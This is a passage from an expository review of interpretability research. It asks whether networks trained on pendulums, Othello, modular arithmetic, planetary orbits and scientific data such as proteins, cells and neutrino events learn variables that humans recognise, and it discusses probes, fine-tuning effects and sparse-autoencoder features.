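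Other groups have obtained readable variables by adding constraints. Zhang and Lipson attribute the original difficulty to the many equally good choices of variable. They required variables that change smoothly and obey a law simple enough for a small network to model, and they report a stronger correlation with human variables. *LyTimeT* (2025), also from Columbia, reports a further improvement from a network that ignores distracting backgrounds. The ring-shaped map of angle and velocity that Martini and colleagues found is another example. They describe their pendulum as a physical one, but their 1,200 videos appear to be Chen and colleagues' single-pendulum set, which Zhang and Lipson list as simulated.

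Models with more physics built in come closer still. *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) used the Hamiltonian form of mechanics, which pairs each position with a momentum instead of a velocity. For the double pendulum, the two active directions in the learned representation corresponded to the two arm angles. The momenta in this form of mechanics show how a textbook quantity could escape a search. For the upper arm it is

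p₁ = aΩ₁ + b cos(θ₁ − θ₂) Ω₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles, Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the angular velocities, and a and b depend on the masses and lengths. In the filmed pendulum b is about a quarter of a, so p₁ would correlate with the upper arm's velocity but never match it. Chen's team may have tried this combination among the others. The case for a recoding is good for the single pendulum and fair for the double one, though nobody has published a translation of the two unnamed variables.

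### Mine and yours

One change of wording made an encoding readable in OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The model is given neither the board nor the rules, and learns to predict which moves are legal next.

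*Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Nonlinear probes did well and linear ones did poorly, which suggested that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the squares according to whose turn it was.

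| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square scores 61.8%, so the linear probe for colour had found little beyond which squares were occupied. A line of algebra explains why. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour, with +1 for black, is then

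c = s × m

No weighted sum of s and m equals their product, c, so a linear probe can recover m easily and still fail completely on c. A nonlinear probe can learn to multiply the two.

The labels "mine" and "yours" suit the model's task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the model predicts moves for both sides in alternation, and that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. These labels therefore let the model use one set of rules for both sides instead of separate rules for black and white. A person watching the game has no such reason to prefer "mine" and "yours".

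Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they pushed the activations for one square from "yours" towards "mine" and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors per position without the change and 0.10 with it. They also found, without setting out to look for it, a direction for discs that had just been flipped.

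### Boards with the same legal moves

The board does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the model may use shortcuts that need only part of the position.

Vafa and colleagues found a related weakness using their inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a model on random labels for states and checks how it extrapolates. They trained five kinds of network on Othello moves, and each network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time. But on new tasks, the transformer treated many different boards alike. It scored 0.624 out of 1 for telling boards apart, lower than an untrained transformer's 0.843.

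As in the test with five positions, the researchers suspected that the networks were grouping states by the moves they allow. Two boards can differ in the colour of several discs and still have the same legal moves, and a network trained only to predict moves does not need to distinguish them. For the transformer, the score was 0.458 between boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 between boards with different ones. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced often had some wrong squares but the correct set of legal moves.

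This grouping can only be part of the explanation, because 0.625 is also far below 1. The networks had also kept some information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without earlier training. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. They found that the models had learned very similar board features, and concluded that the evidence for an internal board is considerably stronger than before.

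These findings are compatible. The board can be read from the activations, and the model uses it to choose moves, but after fine-tuning on only 100 examples the model extrapolates partly from a coarser description of the board. Someone who wanted only legal moves would never notice this, but a task that depended on the colour of one corner disc could expose it.

### Addition by rotation

Clock arithmetic wraps around, so 10 o'clock plus five hours is 3 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add this way on a clock with 113 hours. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network's weights varied periodically with the input numbers and showed no sign of that procedure. The periodicity led the researchers to apply a Fourier transform, which breaks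 a pattern into waves, and they found that a few frequencies accounted for nearly all of the pattern.

The network had turned each number into an angle. For an input a, it calculated cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a whole number of turns divided by 113. It then combined the two inputs by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

together with the matching rule for the sine. Finally it gave each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is largest when its angle is zero, which happens when c is the correct answer. A multiple of 113 changes the angle only by whole turns, so the wrapping takes care of itself.

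With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. If w is one full turn divided by 113, for example, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers removed these frequencies, the network failed, and when they removed all the others, it performed slightly better. Their formula therefore described what the network used to get its answers, as well as fitting its activations.

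Recognising the mathematics does not always settle the method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks place the numbers on circles in the same way but then average the two positions:

½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

The average contains the sum a + b, but it shrinks to zero when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the network must rely on other frequencies for those cases. A probe for position on the circle would give the same result for both methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three larger, general-purpose language models represent ordinary numbers on a helix and add them using a version of the rotation method.

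Engineers sometimes deliberately choose variables that differ from the textbook ones. In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman showed that a complicated law of motion becomes linear in suitable variables, although it may take infinitely many of them. Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, trained autoencoders to find small sets of such variables. A damped pendulum needed three, one more than the two that describe its state, because a linear law with two variables could not reproduce how its frequency changes with the size of the swing. A standard model of an oscillating particle with two resting positions needed six, while earlier methods had used between 21 and 1,000.

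Some of the learned sets of variables were smaller than the textbook's. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell has four variables, but Moore and colleagues predicted its behaviour with three, which they take as a sign of redundancy in the original four. For a weather model with 40 variables, they needed only 14. But both systems were settling into repeating cycles, and once a system is on such a cycle, one number giving its position on the cycle is enough to specify its state. The textbook variables may be redundant only under those conditions.

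An expert in dynamics can interpret the learned variables, although none of them is an angle or a voltage. One that approaches zero as the pendulum settles identifies the resting position, and one that stays nearly constant shows which of two resting places the particle will reach. Such variables are an unusual way to describe a pendulum, but researchers had written about them for decades. In Pratt School of Engineering's *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025), Chen says that compact linear models can be connected to existing scientific methods.

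### Image features that look like noise

Image classifiers provide a harder case. It has been known since 2013 that a change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier call a dog a frog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such changes work because they alter patterns that really do help to identify the object. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

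average of y × f(x) > 0

over images x, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this remains true when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image:

average of [ minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the stricter condition. For example, a feature might add up faint differences over all 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture. If each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 14. An adversary can move the sum by about 31 by shifting every number by 0.01 in the right direction, a change nobody would see.

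To test their claim, Ilyas and colleagues took the training pictures from a standard ten-class set and changed each one faintly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the next class on the list. They then gave the picture that label. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with every dog called a frog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. A network that had learned the visible patterns would have called the dogs frogs and scored close to zero. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the faint patterns must have carried information about the classes.

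The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, suggests that such patterns may be artefacts of the way these networks process images rather than properties of the world, and that artefacts can still be useful. For example, the drop in a siren's pitch as an ambulance passes is an artefact. It comes from the relative motion of the siren and the listener, not from a change in the siren, and a listener who understands this can use the drop to work out the ambulance's speed. On Buckner's view, people need a similar understanding of the image patterns before deciding whether to discard or study them.

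Later evidence partly supports the artefact reading. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features help networks trained on labelled images but are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. A real property of dogs should help both kinds of network. But people may be somewhat sensitive to these patterns too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023), people saw two altered copies of a picture and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. They chose the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were too small to see.

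### What would explain an unexplained variable

These mismatches fall into five kinds, which call for different evidence.

| Kind of mismatch | Main cases | Evidence for placing a variable here |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding | Single pendulum; probably the double pendulum | The learned and human variables predict each other accurately |
| Different frame of reference | "Mine" and "yours" in Othello | A simple rule connects them once it includes the observer's position or turn |
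| Coarser grouping | Othello boards with the same legal moves | The human variables predict the learned one but not the reverse, and the training task ignores what is lost |
| Known idea from another field | Clock arithmetic; linear variables for a pendulum | An existing formula fits, and removing what it describes damages the predictions |
| Unexplained | Lava lamp, flames, many non-robust image features | None of the above, so far |

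The kinds can overlap. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white, so this case is also a recoding. A separate category is still useful because it gives researchers a reason to look for a missing fact about the observer before trying more complicated probes.

Two simple experiments could supply the missing evidence about the two unnamed double-pendulum variables. Researchers could train the network to predict half a second ahead instead of a few frames. A velocity error of 88 degrees per second would then become an angle error of about 44 degrees if nothing corrected it, so the network would have to store velocity more precisely. If regressions then recovered the velocities, poor precision was probably the main problem. Researchers could also try to predict one training run's variables from another's. Success would show that the runs had encoded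 the same information in different forms, even if no one had named it yet.

The lava lamp is harder because nobody has a list of correct variables to compare with the learned ones. Researchers could change the lamp's heating or the amount of wax and see which learned variables respond. They could also change one learned variable at a time, decode the result into video, and show it to someone who studies fluids. If a variable tracked the temperature difference between the top and bottom of the lamp, for instance, it would move out of the last row of the table.

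## What networks trained on planetary orbits learned

Physics has two well-known ways to predict where a planet will be next. Kepler described its path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton described a force that pulls the planet towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance. SciNet recovered heliocentric angles from circular orbits, which give little reason to prefer either theory. Three later studies used more realistic orbits. One recovered Newton's law, one found no recognisable law, and one found either Kepler's variables or Newton's, depending on how many past positions the network received.

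The two methods use past positions differently. With the Sun at the origin, every point (x, y) on an elliptical orbit satisfies

√(x² + y²) = p − e₁x − e₂y

where p sets the size of the orbit, and e₁ and e₂ set its elongation and orientation. Each observed position gives one equation in these three unknowns. Three positions therefore determine the ellipse, and further ones help to average out errors. Kepler's second law, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, then gives the planet's place on the ellipse at any later time.

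Newton's method needs only the last two positions. Without a force, the planet would simply repeat its last step, and the Sun's pull bends the path inwards. For a short time step Δt,

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before − Δt² × GM × r_now/|r_now|³

where r is the planet's position and GM is the strength of the Sun's pull. Suppose a planet follows a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. It is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Repeating the last step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The Sun's pull shifts that inwards by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to about 0.0001.

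If GM is known, the two descriptions contain the same information, because a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and where it is on that ellipse, and vice versa. Similarly, a pendulum's state can be described by its angle and velocity or by its energy and phase.

### A network given Newton's laws of motion

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) and kept another three years for testing. The positions, at 30-minute intervals, came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates them from a model of gravity fitted to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. The data therefore describe the real solar system but are not raw observations.

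The design follows the graph network of Cranmer and colleagues, with Newton's laws of motion added. For each pair of bodies, a small network takes their relative position and one adjustable number per body, and calculates a vector. This vector is the force on one body, and its negative is the force on the other, as Newton's third law requires. The program then divides the total force on each body by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration, following Newton's second law, F = ma.

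Together these two laws force the adjustable numbers to be masses. Let v be a body's adjustable number and m its true mass, and suppose the network correctly predicts how much each body accelerates each other one. Body j accelerates body i by Gm_j/r², so the vector acting on i must have length v_i × Gm_j/r². By the same reasoning, the vector acting on j must have length v_j × Gm_i/r². The third law makes the two lengths equal, which gives

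v_i × m_j = v_j × m_i

The ratio v/m is therefore the same for every body. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1, so every other body's number should equal its mass relative to the Sun's.

The network still had to learn the values of the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. The researchers made this easier too. They randomly rotated the whole system during training, so that no direction in space was special, and they used logarithms for masses, distances and the size of the force. In logarithms, Newton's law becomes

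log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r

which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and networks learn such functions easily.

After training, the learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched the force network's outputs. Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than 100 million candidates. When they replaced the force network with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. Orbits calculated from the formula also stayed accurate for longer than the network's, which drifted after several months.

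The largest remaining errors in the estimated masses were for bodies that barely affect anything else. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus, for example, have no moons, so their masses are hard to infer. A better network would not fix these errors, because the data don't contain enough information to identify the masses.

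Lemos and colleagues say they could rediscover the law only because they had built in so much. Their network had slots for force and mass before training began. The experiment shows that a network can fill those slots correctly, but not whether it would create them by itself.

### A transformer without those laws

Vafa and colleagues gave their network much less help. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each next position. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, the units in which a transformer receives its input. The researchers sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide. On new solar systems, the model explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position (an R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about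 a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

The inductive bias probe fine-tunes a model on small data sets to see how it extrapolates. The transformer did poorly on it, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states. Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the model had learned Newton's theory by fine-tuning it to output the force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly.

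For a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that gave its predictions from the two masses and the distance. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

This formula doesn't contain the distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the formula is nearly constant, because that mass never exceeded 0.001 in the simulations.

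For comparison, the researchers built an oracle that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force by averaging the two most similar training cases. The same formula search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search worked when the predictions were good.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their appendix suggests a simpler explanation. One fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and each of the five samples was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. Probably no short formula fitted the predictions well, so the search returned a different bad approximation each time. The model still failed the test, but the five formulas are weak evidence that it contained five laws.

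The oracle also had the advantage of knowing the masses. In these simulations the planets do not pull on each other and barely move their star, so a planet's path depends very little on its mass, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by giving the transformer the correct force at two moments in each test system, which it could have used to work out the scale.

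Missing masses cannot explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that mass did not matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. The formula from that model was m₁/eʳ, which grows with mass and shrinks with distance but is not an inverse-square law.

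### Smooth coordinates, noisy histories and short memories

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what the transformer had lacked. They used a simpler simulation, with one planet orbiting a fixed star whose pull was always the same, and made three changes.

The first change was to replace the bins with ordinary continuous coordinates. A transformer represents each bin by its own list of numbers, which are random at the start of training, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the model that Vafa's team had released and found that a linear formula could recover a bin's coordinate from its list with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit redrawn from these lists broke up into four blurred clouds. A model needs accurate distances to calculate an inverse-square force.

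In small experiments with sine waves, the error in this learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because nearby positions already have similar values. The original model may have held a better map in a nonlinear form, which Liu and colleagues accept is possible. Its accurate predictions suggest that it did.

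Continuous coordinates cause a different problem in long forecasts, where the model has to use its own predictions as inputs. With bins, a small error often disappears because the prediction is rounded to the correct bin. With continuous coordinates, the errors built up until simulated planets fell into the star or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so that the model learned to predict from imperfect histories. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates did better than bins at every data set size. Without noise, bins could do better when there was a lot of data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and rejected them.

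These two changes made the model accurate, but still not Newtonian. The third change limited how many past positions the model received. Newton's method needs only two, so Liu and colleagues compared a model that received the last two positions with one that received the last 100. They then trained linear probes to read out two sets of quantities.

| What the linear probe reads | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
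|---|---|---|
| Force (size and components) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The ellipse quantities were half the ellipse's length, half its width, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the star and is longer for more elongated orbits. As the researchers lengthened the history, the force became steadily harder to read and the ellipse quantities became easier to read.

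The model with the longer history also predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its resistance to noise. If each position has a random error with a spread of 0.1, the noise level that worked best in their forecasts, then doubling one position and subtracting another, as the step formula does, gives an error with a spread of about 0.22. That would be much larger than the 0.04 that the Sun's pull contributes in the circular example. A fit to 100 positions averages out most of the noise.

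Bins have a similar effect. In the weekly data that Vafa and colleagues used, the Sun's pull moves Earth about one bin per week from where it would otherwise have gone, and moves Jupiter about a twenty-seventh of a bin. A model could hardly detect Jupiter's acceleration from a few recent positions, so it made sense to use a long history. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Newton's variables emerged clearly only when the researchers withheld information that would have improved the predictions, so the more Newtonian of the two models was less accurate.

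The better model encoded quantities that astronomers have used for centuries. Someone who had probed it only for force would have got an R² of 0.9 and might have concluded that it had learned a defective version of Newton's theory. Failing to find one human concept is therefore weak evidence that an encoding is alien, especially when people have more than one good theory of the subject. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu points out that people predict the flight of a ball without integrating Newton's equations, probably by extending a curve.

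The probes do not show which quantities either model uses, as was also true of the spring models of Kantamneni and colleagues. The force in these simulations depends only on the planet's current position, which both models receive. The drop to 0.9 therefore means that force is harder to read with a linear formula, not that the information is lost.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian model would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Giving the planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit would test this. Newton's method needs only two positions recorded after the push, whereas an ellipse fitted to the whole history would be wrong until the history no longer included positions from before the push. The test would also show whether the long-history model relies on an ellipse.

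Their explanation may not fully apply to the transformer that Vafa's team trained, which had to handle stars of different masses and two different time steps. Their probes also required them to name a target in advance, and they could look for the ellipse only because Kepler had already described it.

A model can also fit one of Kepler's laws without using Kepler's theory. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. The frequencies in its latent representation scaled with orbit size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. But any model that reproduces the orbits accurately must get their periods right, and the periods obey this law. The result is good evidence that the model learned the timing of the orbits accurately, but it gives little reason to think the model uses Kepler's theory instead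 of Newton's.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa and colleagues' test damaged the representation it was supposed to measure. The test relied on fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights and can erase what the model had learned. Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the model without fine-tuning it. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions.

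The researchers found that fine-tuning mostly altered the deeper layers, where the planet's speed and distance became harder to read. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if gravity pushed the planet away.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues studied a network that had failed to learn to simulate exploding stars. A linear probe for energy on the unchanged network reached a correlation of about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the new task from scratch.

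The evidence that the orbit model had learned Newton's law is only moderate. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variance, and the probe's average error was about 25%. The best formula the researchers found for its predictions was 0.1/r² plus an unexplained term made of sines. They also chose which layer to probe by its score on the same test data, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, and they did not list an untrained transformer among their controls.

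The two studies can both be right. As with the board in Othello, force may be fairly easy to read from the original model even though the model does not rely on it when learning a new task. Vafa and colleagues' result matters to someone who plans to fine-tune such a model, whatever caused it, but it is a much less reliable guide to what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) call the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that researchers cannot simply extract explanations from a finished model and have to encourage explanatory structure during training. Internò and colleagues' work weakens the example, since some of the physics was readable before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports the recommendation, because the length of the history determined which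 theory was easier to read.

In a milder intervention, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the binned coordinates and the long history but also trained the model to report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Kepler's equal-area rule expresses the same fact geometrically. Over five training runs, the average squared error of long forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–Sun distances), with improvement in every run. However, training on angular momentum gave better forecasts than training on a non-conserved control quantity in only three of the five runs, so it is not clear how much conservation itself contributed.

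In the same study, forecasts again became more accurate without becoming more faithful to physics. One model predicted each planet's movement relative to its star. Adding a component that used the bodies' relative positions and motions cut its forecast error from 0.20 to 0.06, but increased the drift in the forecasts' angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.61 on the researchers' scale. Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test with fine-tuning. They scored each predicted force by the cosine of the angle between it and the true force, so 1 is a perfect match in direction and 0 is a right angle. The plain transformer averaged 0.34. The best version, which used relative positions and an extra training task about how its representation of each body changes over time, reached 0.54. That comparison rests on a single pretraining run, and even the best version's predicted forces pointed well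 away from the star on average.

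## Sparse features in scientific foundation models

A sparse autoencoder can reveal quantities that nobody thought to probe for, because researchers name its features only after training it. Since 2024, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to scientific foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data, such as protein sequences or microscope images, and then reused for many tasks. They report both the share of known concepts that have a matching feature and the share of features that match a known concept, and these two percentages are easy to confuse. In protein models, the first can reach about half, while the second is much lower.

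### Protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 is a family of models trained to fill in missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. The smallest ESM-2 model has six layers of 320 units each. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained a dictionary of about 10,000 features on each of these layers. They compared the places where each feature was active with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database that marks binding sites, structural domains and other parts of proteins.

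They scored each match by F1, which combines precision P (the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the annotated regions) with recall R (the share of the annotation that the feature finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Many features were much narrower than the annotations. One was active at only two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect but its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, giving a feature full credit for a domain if it was active anywhere inside. This raised the feature's F1 to 1.

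By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer scored above 0.5 for some concept, compared with at most 46 of the original units. The gap is smaller in percentage terms, about 24% of features against 14% of units, because the dictionary has more than 30 times as many entries. The number of concepts matched is better evidence, at 143 of the 433 for the features and 15 for the units. Simon and Zou also shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new dictionaries on the shuffled model. None of those features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds tracked individual amino acids, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 had learned.

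The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, however, because a feature that is active somewhere in every annotated domain passes if just over a third of its activations fall inside such a domain. For example, three features passed as detectors of the barrel-shaped part of one family of receptors, but two of them, with scores of 0.79 and 0.61, responded to similar barrels in many other proteins.

Less than 20% of the features across layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept. For the others, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a description of each feature from 40 proteins that activated it to different degrees. They tested the descriptions by using them to predict how strongly a protein would activate the feature. A description can pass this test without picking out a category that a biologist would recognise. One cluster of unmatched features detected glycosyltransferases, a well-known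 family of enzymes, so at least some unmatched features correspond to known biological categories that were missing from the list of Swiss-Prot concepts.

Larger models match more concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares dictionaries of 20,480 features for two versions of ESM-2. Features from the version with 8 million weights matched 72 or 95 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, depending on the type of dictionary, while those from the version with 3 billion weights matched 233. The larger model produced at most 2,677 matching pairs of feature and concept, so at most about 13% of its features matched any concept.

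Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, studied Boltz-2, a co-folding model that predicts the joint structure of a protein and the small molecules (ligands) that bind to it. Their better dictionary matched 53.2% of the concepts they tested when features were scored on whole complexes, but only 29.1% when they were scored on individual amino acids. The scoring rule mattered nearly as much as model size did for ESM-2. A weighted sum of 291 of the 16,384 features explained about half the variance in Boltz-2's own estimates of how tightly a ligand binds. Most of the ten most influential features at each layer were active on ligands. Migliorini and colleagues could not name these features, the most relevant ones for drug design, because databases contain few annotations for ligands.

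### Cells and animals

Single-cell measurements of gene activity are harder to annotate, since each cell is described by a list of thousands of genes and their activity levels. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on two models of this kind of data, scGPT and scVI, using immune cells. To interpret a feature, they took cells that strongly activated it and found the most similar cells that did not. They then copied gene values from the second group into the first, one gene at a time, to see which genes the feature depended on.

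An immunologist examined these genes for 20 features and 20 ordinary units from each model, without knowing which were which. A program also checked whether the genes belonged to known biological pathways. Features were easier to interpret than units by both methods, but nearly half of the features could not be interpreted by either. Claye and colleagues think gaps in biological knowledge explain some of these failures. The exact share of features that can't be interpreted is uncertain because the test used one expert and so few features.

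Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, studied features using microscope images of cells in which experimenters had switched off particular genes. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active in images with a given label than in other images. More than 100 of the 8,192 features scored at least 0.1, a weak association, for groups of related genes. Some of the most selective features tracked cell type, but others tracked the batch, meaning the experiment that produced the image. A batch feature is accurate and helps reconstruct the activations, but it reflects differences between experiments rather than the biology of the cell.

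The best features were almost as selective for genetic changes as the best of 964 measurements that experts designed by hand. One feature responded to the loss of proteins that hold neighbouring cells together. In five images, an expert judged that 31 of 124 cells had escaped the genetic change, and the feature was weak on 27 of those. Donhauser and colleagues still call the features incomplete, because a probe on the sparse reconstruction identified subtle genetic changes less accurately than a probe on the original activations.

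In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained 16,384 sparse features on a general image model's representations of ordinary photographs, then tested them on labelled everyday scenes. About 26% of the object classes had a feature that detected them at least moderately well, compared with 8% for principal components, the main directions of variation in the representations. On pictures of fish, features picked out parts such as the head and the dorsal fin.

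Their approach to the unmatched features was to rank them by their relevance to a question. For butterflies of the genus *Heliconius*, in which some subspecies mimic others, they scored each feature by

selectivity = 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the chance that the feature is stronger in a random picture of one subspecies than in a random picture of the other. The highest-ranked features included traits that specialists already use to tell the subspecies apart. A biologist could therefore examine a handful of features instead of 16,384, though Beattie and colleagues leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

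### Readable but unused features in a neutrino model

A feature can match a concept without affecting the model's output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) tested for this in PolarBERT, a transformer trained on simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino telescope made of light sensors frozen into the Antarctic ice. A neutrino that interacts in or near the ice can produce faint light. Each sensor that detects some of this light records a pulse with a time and a charge, which measures brightness. PolarBERT condenses all the pulses from one event into 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses these numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from.

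Some pulses are flagged as "auxiliary" because no neighbouring sensor detected light at nearly the same time, which makes them more likely to be noise. The researchers described events with very few auxiliary pulses as "clean".

Their dictionary had 1,024 features, with an average of 16 active per event. They chose these settings by how well the dictionary reconstructed the activations, without using physical labels. Replacing the 256 numbers with their sparse reconstruction moved the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average, while replacing them with their mean over all events moved it by 56 degrees. The dictionary therefore kept nearly everything the direction head needed, so if deleting a feature had no effect, poor reconstruction could not be the reason.

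Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used separate sets of events for separate validation steps. They first searched for features associated with a concept, such as cleanliness, and then checked each association on new events. Next they compared events with similar pulse counts, total charge and true direction, to rule out features that tracked one of these instead of the concept. They repeated the analysis with four dictionaries that differed only in random seed. Finally, they deleted or overwrote the surviving features and compared the effect with that of changing unrelated features that were active about as often.

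Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the concepts tested. The clearest exception was a feature for bright, clean events, with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 after matching. This AUROC is the chance that the feature is stronger for a random bright, clean event than for a random dim, auxiliary one. Another feature tracked auxiliary activity. No feature in the final layer passed the tests for position in the detector, but a dictionary trained on the second layer had a feature for depth, with an AUROC of 0.99. A concept missing from one dictionary may therefore be present elsewhere in the model.

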